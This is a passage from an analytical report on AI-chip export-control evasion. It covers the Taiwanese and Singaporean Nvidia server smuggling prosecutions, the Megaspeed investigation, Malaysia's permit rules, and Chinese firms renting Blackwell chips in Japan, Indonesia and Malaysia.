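Prosecutors say that the head of Flying Tiger, who is still wanted, made more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers that got through, or about $290,000 each. That is plausible, since The Next Web reports that a B300 server sells in China for around $1 million, nearly double its American price. His alleged gain per server would be somewhat more than half the difference.

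Eight defendants face charges of breach of trust and forgery. Prosecutors charged the ninth over money allegedly taken out of Albatron with false invoices. The Associated Press says prosecutors want five years in prison for four of the defendants, including the Nvidia manager, while 葉 (2026), in *快訊／海削6.8億！74台輝達B300走私中國 檢起訴9人最重求刑6年*, reports that the longest term they requested is six years. The reports mention no pleas. Prosecutors complained that the Nvidia manager showed a "clearly poor attitude" after the offense, which suggests that he has not confessed.

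Nvidia, which prosecutors have not accused, said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. It has also removed more than half of its Asian customers from the approved list, according to The Next Web. Super Micro said its cooperation with investigators had led to the arrest of its two former employees.

### One network or two?

The public evidence points to two separate schemes, with no defendant in common. The American case concerns a Southeast Asian buyer and H100, H200 and B200 chips, while in the Taiwanese case the supposed user was in Taiwan and the chip was the B300. The American case is also much larger, with $2.5 billion in sales to Company-1, compared with 130 servers ordered by Flying Tiger. The Keelung investigation began after the American indictment but is independent, according to the Taiwanese report that covered Super Micro's internal inquiry.

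Both cases involve Super Micro's Taiwan office, false end users and a staged inspection, but these similarities have simpler explanations. Super Micro is a large seller of Nvidia servers, and anyone trying to resell them in China had to get past the same checks. The two schemes also overlapped. Prosecutors say Flying Tiger began looking for a way to resell servers in February 2025, a few months before the busiest weeks described in the American indictment.

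So far, no public allegation connects the two groups, but the same buyers or brokers may have used both routes. Neither set of prosecutors has publicly named all the Chinese customers. Sun's testimony and the arrest of Steven Chang could lead to evidence of a link.

### What Taiwan changed

In 2022 Taiwan made economic espionage a crime, with long prison terms for giving critical technology to China or other foreign powers. It later put advanced chip manufacturing on the list of protected technologies. In June 2025, after the Sophgo affair, it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of companies that Taiwanese firms need government permission to supply.

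The 2025 change brought Taiwanese law closer to the American controls, but it would not have stopped Sophgo's order if TSMC believed Sophgo was the real customer. More practically, it gave Taiwan's own authorities power over a Taiwanese firm that knowingly supplied Huawei.

Taiwan protects the knowledge of how to make advanced chips more strictly than it controls products containing them. 何 (2026) says in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰* that exporting the smuggled servers from Taiwan to China did not directly break Taiwanese law, although American rules applied. One reason may be that Taiwan has modeled its list of controlled goods on the EU's. The Next Web reports that the EU list does not cover advanced AI chips because Russia blocked an agreement on them in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

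This helps explain why prosecutors, as in Norway's Kongsberg case, based the charges on the lies told to obtain and ship the goods. Forgery and breach of trust carry much shorter sentences than export offenses do in the United States, where Liaw faces up to 20 years on the main count alone. They also would not cover a dealer who deceived nobody and declared that his servers were going to China.

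## Nvidia servers through Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore came under suspicion because of how much revenue Nvidia reported from customers with billing addresses there. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, those customers accounted for $23.7 billion, or 18.1 percent, of Nvidia's revenue, according to the data site Voronoi (2025). Nvidia said that goods shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 percent.

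Few people outside the industry cared about this gap until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI tool that cut the value of American technology stocks by about $1 trillion. Some in Washington suspected that DeepSeek had trained its model on smuggled chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter to Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, and asked for strict licensing rules for any country unwilling to crack down on shipments to China.

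### What the billing figure measures

A large company may use one office as the billing address for equipment that goes to data centers in several countries. Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in February 2025 that this explained the gap between Nvidia's billing and deliveries. In the three months to October 2024, he said, Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its sales to Singapore but delivered less than 1 percent there, mostly for large companies and the government (Fortune (2025)). According to Wccftech, some of the revenue billed to Singapore was unrelated to AI because several makers of gaming graphics cards are based there.

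Nvidia gave more detail that August, when sales billed to Singapore reached $10.1 billion in a single quarter. It said that customers based in the United States accounted for 99 percent of the "controlled data center compute revenue" billed there, as Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China*. The other 1 percent could have been worth up to about $100 million that quarter. Nvidia's statement covers only three months and only the chips' buyers, who are not always their users.

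A few months later Nvidia began to sort its revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, and the line for Singapore disappeared. According to *Segment Information* in its annual report, Nvidia made the change because headquarters are a better guide to where its revenue comes from. The company also recalculated earlier years, so the two methods can be compared for fiscal 2025.

| Nvidia's revenue, fiscal 2025 ($ billion) | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
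|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China | 17.1 | 25.0 (including Hong Kong) |
| Other countries | 7.9 | 4.4 |

Customers headquartered in Singapore are now among the "other countries," so they bought at most $4.4 billion worth. At least $19 billion of the sales billed to Singapore must therefore have been to American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies, which supports Singapore's explanation.

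The second column is less favorable to Nvidia because Chinese companies bought $7.9 billion more than Nvidia billed to China. At least that much therefore went to Chinese customers with billing addresses elsewhere, and Singapore is an obvious candidate. But those purchases may well have been legal. Until April 2025 Nvidia could sell China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American rules, without a license, and the totals also include gaming cards.

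Neither column would reveal the diversions that Singapore's prosecutors have alleged. The buyers ordered servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, and Nvidia would normally have recorded the chips inside as sales to the server makers. The amounts are also too small to stand out. The largest sum prosecutors have mentioned in court is $390 million, about 0.3 percent of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025.

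### The Aperia case

The Singapore police began investigating after an anonymous tip, which home affairs minister K. Shanmugam said had not come from any government. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three of them the next day. Alan Wei was chief executive of Aperia Group, a Singapore technology business, and Aaron Woon was its head of sales. The third, a Chinese national named Li Ming, controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

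On 3 March, Shanmugam said that Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them on to Malaysia (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). His ministry thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips under American export controls. It did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination, so it had asked the American and Malaysian governments for records. When asked whether any of the servers had reached DeepSeek, Shanmugam refused to speculate.

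Ten days later prosecutors told a court the case involved transactions worth $390 million. They believed Wei had paid himself tens of millions of dollars in dividends and Woon had received a bonus in the millions, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Wei's lawyer said he wanted proof of the value.

In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, with fraud. In July they charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life with false representation. They also added money-laundering charges against the three Aperia executives and a charge of fraudulent trading against Li. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the allegations. Between November 2023 and February 2025, the Aperia executives allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that one of their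 companies would be the end user of the servers.

Li allegedly told Super Micro that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others. If the charge is right, this cover story explained why a little-known company wanted so many expensive machines. The police barred the sale of a bungalow worth S$55 million (about US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

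The 917 servers in many headlines are from this case. On 13 November 2026, prosecutors in Singapore brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, 34, one for each transaction in which two companies bought the servers from Aperia International. Shi was a director of one buyer, Superphi, and chief operating officer of the other, NJ Global Financial. Both companies also face charges. The police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, AsiaOne reports.

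If prosecutors can prove these sales, their case against Aperia becomes much stronger, because a company that sells 917 servers is not the end user. Dividing the earlier $390 million by 917 gives about $425,000 a server, a plausible price for a machine with Nvidia's best chips, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same goods.

Five people and six companies now face charges. More than twenty months after the first arrests, reports of the hearings include no pleas or trial date. The allegations, including the central one that the buyers lied, therefore remain untested in court. The authorities have not said publicly where the servers went after Malaysia.

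### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore's home affairs ministry said in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries." The American controls on AI chips are unilateral in this sense because the Wassenaar members have not agreed on them.

Prosecutors therefore charged the men with fraud by false representation, with Dell and Super Micro as the alleged victims. Shanmugam explained the offense as making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, from techpartner.news, quotes charge sheets alleging that the buyers assured their suppliers they would not pass the servers to anyone except the authorized recipient.

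To prove the charge, prosecutors have to show what the buyers told the suppliers and that it was false. They do not have to show that the servers reached China, or even that the chips were under American control, which are the hardest facts to prove from Singapore. As in the Norwegian and Taiwanese cases, prosecutors are charging the lies, but the maximum penalty in Singapore is much heavier, at 20 years.

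A fraud case depends on the supposed victim's help, because the best evidence of what a buyer promised is in the supplier's files, which are abroad. The ministry says Super Micro gave "limited cooperation" in the related investigation of a company called Megaspeed. Singaporean officials raised this with the American authorities in July 2025 and have repeated the request several times since September 2025, with little result.

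American prosecutors have accused a Super Micro co-founder of helping a different buyer in Southeast Asia deceive the company's inspectors. Defense lawyers in Singapore could use that indictment to argue that people at Super Micro knew where such servers were going. The argument would help the Aperia executives less with their purchases from Dell and Asus, because nobody has made a comparable accusation about those companies.

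Shanmugam had also suggested in March 2025 that companies might have misled Singapore's agencies in customs documents. Customs officers were looking into offenses under the import and export laws at the time, but the charges reported since are for fraud, fraudulent trading and money laundering.

### Who controlled Megaspeed

The police investigation that began in February 2025 also covered Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* put Megaspeed and the 917 servers in one headline, which makes them look like a single case. *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters explainer on AsiaOne, calls the fraud prosecution unrelated. The ministry describes one investigation of several companies. Megaspeed's servers also went through Singapore to Malaysia, but no public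 charge connects the company with Aperia, and prosecutors have not charged it with anything.

Megaspeed dates from 2015, when it was called 7Road International and was an offshoot of the Chinese games company 7Road. It took its present name in March 2023. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, presumably counting from the 2023 relaunch, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its website offers customers the use of Nvidia's H100 and newer GB200 systems.

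Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. Yet according to its cash-flow statement, it spent less than $1 million on investments in 2024. If most of the new assets were servers, Megaspeed must have acquired them on credit or had someone else pay, and the published figures do not show who that was.

It is also unclear who ran Megaspeed. On paper, it belongs entirely to Swiftdata, another Singapore company, founded in October 2023. The only officers listed for either firm are a director, Tan Yong Peng, and a company secretary, both Singapore citizens. Media reports say that Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident also known as Huang Le, stopped being Megaspeed's managing director after eight months, at about the time Tan arrived.

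The home affairs ministry nevertheless says she was the chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers of Megaspeed when the police investigated her in 2025. Megaspeed says she left that August. The police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. This matters for export controls because a supplier checking Megaspeed's registered owners and officers would have found two Singaporeans and another Singapore company. American investigators have been looking into Megaspeed's ownership for more than a year.

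### What the investigators allege

In 2024 the United States began investigating whether Megaspeed had smuggled Nvidia chips into China. The fullest public account is ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), which draws on a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang.

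Megaspeed also sold Chinese clients remote access to chips, which was generally legal at the time. Remote access is easy to confuse with smuggling because a Chinese company uses the chips in both cases. An inspector has to find the servers to tell which has occurred.

The Singapore government says it first learned of American interest in Megaspeed through the BIS check on 24 June 2025. Police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and took her passport. They wanted to know whether companies had sent servers from Malaysia to another destination, contrary to their declarations in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the attorney-general's office, the police concluded that they lacked enough evidence that she had committed an offense over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, barred her from returning and gave back her passport. She left that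 day.

The decision does not clear the company. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. After the United States blacklisted the company in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). But Alice Huang, whom investigators considered one of Megaspeed's key controllers, is now in China, so they no longer have easy access to her.

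Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary imported AI hardware and then exported it to other countries, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Reuters. The Singapore police could not determine this from Singapore, and Malaysia has not announced a result.

Indonesian investigators have found the most suggestive physical evidence so far. Earlier in 2026, at the FBI's request, police searched premises of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary for Nvidia chips. They found no chips, only server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). A senior Indonesian official who was not authorized to speak to reporters said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia. Investigators believed that much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet.

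The empty racks show only that the chips were not at that site. It is also hard to believe that the jet carried large quantities. A server with eight H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, and a company with $3 billion in assets could own thousands of them. Smugglers could have flown out the chips and left the rest of the servers, but the official did not claim to know that. His account also differs from the Singapore ministry's, which describes a route to Malaysia, although the same servers could have passed through both countries.

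On 28 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Nvidia's controlled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. This does not establish that the chips ever belonged to Megaspeed, since Huang no longer worked there and, as the Taiwanese case shows, buyers in China have other sources.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with all American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology. Its director has said it hired an American law firm to review its compliance, and in November the company announced an audit of its inventory. The Super Micro case suggests that the audit would prove little if it only counted boxes.

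### Nvidia's answers and Washington's delay

Nvidia said in October 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted its products. By then Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. A cautious supplier may drop a customer under federal investigation without having found a diversion. But customers and investors who heard only the public statement would not have learned how seriously Nvidia was taking the risk.

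The question became much more prominent in November 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November after admitting to a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Nvidia announced his reinstatement on 23 November. The board voted unanimously, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, after concluding that he posed no risk to national security.

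The relationship matters for chip sales if it helped Megaspeed buy hardware. The Justice Department has been investigating the relationship but has not announced a finding that it did. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner quickly in 2023, which deserves an explanation. It also stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, two months before Alice Huang left the company, which counts somewhat against favoritism. But Commerce officials had asked for the sales records only a month before sales stopped, so Nvidia may have been reacting to that request.

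The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026, seventeen months after Nvidia's decision. Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia, whereas the Entity List also applies to server makers and dealers who might sell to the same customer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the delay, saying that other departments had pushed for a listing and "Commerce had the pen." President Trump defended Lutnick as careful not to upset China. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts had proposed a law that would have forced a decision within 30 days.

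The listing covers seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed's owner, Swiftdata, and its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. BIS will normally refuse a license to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the rule and did not say that a diversion occurred. Some news reports said the United States had alleged that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Officials do suspect this, but they did not need to prove it to list the company.

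Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favors tougher controls, doubted that the listing would work. The listing omitted a footnote that BIS often uses to extend a ban to foreign-made goods containing American technology, and factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. BIS replied that its rules already cover AI chips made anywhere, so selling them to Megaspeed is now illegal. If BIS is right, the footnote was unnecessary, but McGuire's objection would matter if a foreign dealer challenged the rule in court.

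The listing quickly affected Megaspeed's landlords. DayOne, a Singapore data-center operator that hopes to sell shares in the United States, told its lenders that it was ending its contract with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, which had leased 18 megawatts of capacity. DayOne first approached the lenders on 24 November, the day after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

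The American and Singaporean governments have each implied that the other could have done more. American lawmakers had accused Singapore of serving as a route for smuggled chips. Singapore says it opened a case without waiting for a request, charged people with offenses that carry 20 years in prison, and could not get the evidence it needed from American sources.

The dates support part of this. Shanmugam publicly asked the United States for information about servers going through Singapore in March 2025, when the American inquiry into Megaspeed was already under way, but Singapore says it learned of that inquiry only in June. Singapore's position is weaker on the law, because it expects companies to take other countries' export controls into account but punishes them only if they lie.

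Senior officials from the two governments discussed the Megaspeed case in Washington in November 2026 and agreed to keep talking. That month the United States introduced license requirements for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries.

### Malaysia's permits and seizures

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore in adopting the American controls. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needs a permit. The chips were not on Malaysia's control list, so the ministry used the catch-all provision of the 2010 Strategic Trade Act, which was passed after the Khan network used a Malaysian factory. Traders must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment.

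A dealer who openly declared that he was sending Nvidia servers to China would now need a permit in Malaysia. In Singapore, as in Taiwan, a fraud charge would not apply because he would have deceived nobody. The Malaysian rule came too late to cover the Aperia servers, because the alleged false statements to suppliers ended in February 2025.

A permit rule also works only if officers find the shipments that traders do not declare. On 15 October 2026 Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's international airport. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the servers were worth 49.5 million ringgit in total, or about $400,000 each. The shipment was going from one Asian country to another, and the authorities named neither.

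Goods in a free trade zone have often not formally entered the country, which makes these zones convenient for transshipment. The seizure suggests that Malaysian officers are now willing to stop goods that no Malaysian company has bought or sold. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it was working closely with Singapore and the United States against chip smuggling.

Malaysian authorities have so far seized about $25 million worth of chips in cases they link to the same suspected syndicate. That is about 6 percent of the value of the transactions in the Aperia case, whose servers had already passed through Malaysia.

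## Chinese firms renting AI chips in third countries

In the Taiwan and Singapore cases, someone allegedly moved servers across a border and lied about their destination. Remote access requires no smuggling. A data center in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Japan lawfully imports the servers and keeps them, and a Chinese company rents them, trains a model on them from Shanghai and downloads the result. The buyer can truthfully name the data center as the place where the chips will stay.

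Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, says that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's owner, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

### Why the controls did not cover renting

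In January 2009 BIS advised that a company supplying computing power over a network fell outside its regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Under this view, a customer who used a remote computer but never received the computer or its code had not received an export. BIS did not change this position when it began controlling AI chips in October 2022.

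Since November 2023, US rules have required exporters to get a license before sending advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company's office is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). ByteDance therefore could not order Nvidia's Blackwell servers for its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but it could rent identical servers from a company that was not Chinese.

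BIS could have closed part of the gap sooner. Tan points out that it had the power to attach conditions on remote use to its chip export licenses but had not done so. It had much less power over data centers inside the United States, because selling chips to an American company there is not an export. Chinese firms could legally rent chips in those data centers too.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have treated leasing controlled chips abroad to Chinese customers as a violation, according to TechSpot, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025 before its full restrictions took effect. The House of Representatives has twice passed a Remote Access Security Act, which would define remote access as an export. The first version stalled in the Senate. In November 2026, BIS imposed a license requirement on chips bound for data centers that rent large amounts of computing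 power to Chinese firms.

### Tencent's chips in Osaka

The best-known arrangement in an allied country involves Datasection, a Tokyo company that moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure in 2024. It owns B200 chips in a data center near Osaka and rents out access to them (Benzinga, 2025). According to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which summarizes a *Barron's* article, Datasection announced deals for 15,000 Blackwell chips in Osaka and Sydney that would serve "one of the world's largest cloud-service providers." Japan and Australia are treaty allies of the United States.

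Unnamed sources told *Barron's* and the *Financial Times* that the customer was the Chinese technology company Tencent. Asianet Newsable quotes Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, as saying, "I don't say yes; I don't say no."

Datasection's formal customer is NauNau Japan, a Tokyo firm. In the year to March 2026, nearly all of Datasection's AI infrastructure revenue, 30.5 billion yen (about $200 million), came through NauNau, according to W.Media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. Datasection says confidentiality obligations prevent it from naming the company behind NauNau.

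According to Tan, Tencent's deal is worth $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips, or $80,000 a chip. In May 2026 Datasection agreed to pay $325 million for servers containing 5,080 newer B300 chips, or about $64,000 a chip. The rent presumably also covers electricity and staff, but Tencent seems to be paying at least what the hardware costs. Financially, the arrangement is close to a purchase, except that Datasection keeps the machines.

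### INF Tech in Jakarta and ByteDance in Malaysia

The *Wall Street Journal* traced a smaller deal in Indonesia. Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley, bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips from Nvidia and sold them in 32 racks to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. PC Gamer's summary of the investigation reports that Indosat bought the racks after securing a Chinese customer. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health.

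PC Gamer misleadingly says the chips made their way to China, but they stayed in Jakarta. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* notes that INF Tech was not on the Entity List. But a third of the parent company of Aivres, the seller, belongs to Inspur, a Chinese firm that the United States listed in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

ByteDance's plan in Malaysia is much larger. In March 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. Aolani would own and run them, and Aivres would again supply the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware. ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and to meet global customer demand.

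The equipment would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, but Aolani had only about $100 million worth at the time. An operator can hardly finance a twenty-five-fold expansion on its own credit, so either lenders must be relying on ByteDance's commitment to rent or someone else must be paying. Megaspeed's accounts also leave its source of funding unclear. In such cases the legal owner may have little independence from its main customer, even if it complies with every rule.

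Press accounts treated all three arrangements as legal, and Nvidia said the export rules allowed such clouds "by design." But the November 2026 rule has reopened the question by making what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. No public enforcement case has yet tested those assertions.

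### How much computing power Chinese firms rent

Researchers add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on how many operations per second each can perform. A B200 counts as about 2.5. The three arrangements would provide roughly 133,000 H100-equivalents if every planned chip were running, two-thirds of them from ByteDance's Malaysian project.

The most detailed estimate of the total is much higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts rented computing power at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The article gives a plausible range for each known project. The largest and least certain is a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. The estimate also includes ranges for data centers in the rest of Asia, in Europe and in the United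 States, and a multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly picked a random value from each range and added the values up. The median result is only as reliable as the chosen ranges, and the multiplier is largely a guess. ChinaTalk used the same technique to estimate the number of smuggled chips, and news of the Super Micro indictment alone raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

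ChinaTalk added the rented chips to those in China, whether bought, smuggled or made there, and got a total of about 2.8 million. On that estimate, renting supplies more than a third of the computing power Chinese firms can use. ChinaTalk also estimated independently how much computing power the firms would need to train and run their models, and got almost the same total. The agreement is encouraging, but the author admits to a good deal of guesswork, and the demand estimate doesn't directly show how much of the total is rented.

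King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead tried to set limits on the amount. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers sold between 2022 and 2025, then subtracted chips sold to China, chips whose owners do not rent them out and chips that American AI labs use. That left about 9 million available to rent. Chinese firms must be using far fewer than that.

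King's lower limit of 670,000 is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it. That may be too low, since some deals have surely gone unreported, although some of the reported capacity may not have been running yet. About one million is therefore the best available figure for early 2026, but it could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand.

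Chinese firms probably get more computing power from renting chips abroad than from smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The ranges for renting and smuggling overlap, so smuggling could be the larger source. BIS gave no figure of its own when it announced the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

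Chinese companies can probably use the rented chips for large training runs despite delays on the connection to China, though ChinaTalk doubts it. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the data center, and the engineers only have to start the job and watch it. Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested a likelier obstacle, China's restrictions on exporting its users' data.

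Renters may also have to share capacity and wait for an operator to install it, according to a Tom's Hardware report on Chinese companies' talks about renting Rubin, the chip generation after Blackwell.

### What a data center operator can know

An operator knows a good deal about a large customer because the customer has signed a contract, reserved a set number of chips, often for years, and paid for them. Indosat and Aolani reportedly knew who would use the servers before obtaining them.

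Operators usually know much less about what their customers run. According to Tan, cloud providers generally say they do not monitor this, partly to protect privacy, although they technically could. An operator could probably recognize a large training run from the number of chips working together. Learning what the model was for would be harder, since a bank and an army can use the same model.

A customer can also hide its identity by renting through a shell company whose real owner is not on any public register, or hide its engineers' location with a virtual private network. It can split its work among several providers so that none sees the full amount. NauNau Japan is not known to have hidden anything, and Datasection has cited confidentiality, which implies that it knows who the final customer is. But a regulator who checked only Datasection's direct customer would have found a Japanese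 company.

For most of this period, American law did not require foreign operators to check who their customers were. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made cloud providers verify their customers, but never put it into effect. BIS has since used such checks more narrowly. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule on which chips it will license for China, requires buyers to check their customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers how much of their computing power served Chinese firms, but none would say.

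### The dispute over renting

Critics say it makes no sense to refuse to sell a company a chip but let it use the same chip remotely. Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes," according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

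The military argument is strongest for training. Tan notes that renting does not help with autonomous weapons, which need chips on board. But rented chips are good enough for training the most advanced models and analyzing intelligence. Critics also worry that Chinese companies will use American hardware to catch up with American AI developers and take their customers.

Defenders reply that the amounts are small. This is true of INF Tech, whose 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an advanced model but far too few to train a new one. But ByteDance's Malaysian project would be about sixteen times as large.

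Another argument is that the United States can monitor how rented chips are used. American intelligence agencies have legal authority to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers, so they might learn what Chinese developers are building. This argument applies to Oracle's cluster in Johor because Oracle is American, but it is much weaker for Datasection, Indosat and Aolani, which are not. Tan suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centers outside the United States because Washington has less power to collect intelligence there.

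The United States can also cut off Chinese firms' access to rented chips more easily than to smuggled ones. A data center operator that wants more Nvidia servers has a strong reason to obey a new American rule, while the United States has no way to switch off servers already smuggled into China. But a customer that loses access keeps any model it has already trained and downloaded. Tan adds that the United States can use the threat of a cutoff only once, and that China could retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths.

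Nvidia defends such deals on commercial grounds. In a statement on the Datasection deal, quoted by Stocktwits, it called winning the business of such clouds "critical to maintain American technology leadership." A Chinese developer that can rent Nvidia chips has less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. But the Chinese government is pressing companies to adopt domestic chips, so renting may only slow the switch.

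Data center operators in Southeast Asia might also switch to Chinese chips if American rules became too burdensome. Tan takes this risk seriously because the region's market is growing quickly, but notes that Chinese manufacturers have very few AI chips to export now. An operator that refused Nvidia's terms today would struggle to find enough other chips to fill its data center.

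## How often allies were the route, and how the cases compare

Nobody knows what share of diverted technology has reached adversaries through American allies. The eight cases, from Richard Müller's computers to ByteDance's rented chips, can't be used to estimate it, because this report includes only cases that ran through an ally or close partner. Other sources give partial counts, and allies appear in most of those counts. It is much harder to tell whether allies leaked more than other countries did.

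### Why no true rate exists

A diversion rate needs the number of diverted items and the number of items lawfully sent. Governments have a reliable count of neither.

No one knows what fraction of all cases has been detected. In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987), a panel with access to classified intelligence concluded that the few known cases were a limited and perhaps unrepresentative sample. It thought that many diversions, perhaps most, happened outside the United States, and that customs enforcement varied even within CoCom. Uneven enforcement distorts any comparison between countries, because those that search harder for smugglers will find more of them.

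Cases are also hard to assign to a country. In July 1986 American officials uncovered a shipment of computers and electronic equipment worth tens of millions of dollars, which they believed was bound for the Soviet Union. It had gone to Belgium and then to a Turkish buyer in Austria, where the authorities seized it. Belgium and Turkey were CoCom members and Austria was neutral, so the case could count against all three countries or only one.

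The lawful trade is just as poorly recorded. Customs codes mix controlled goods with ordinary ones, and exporters don't have to report what happens to most AI chips after the first sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that BIS require notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner.

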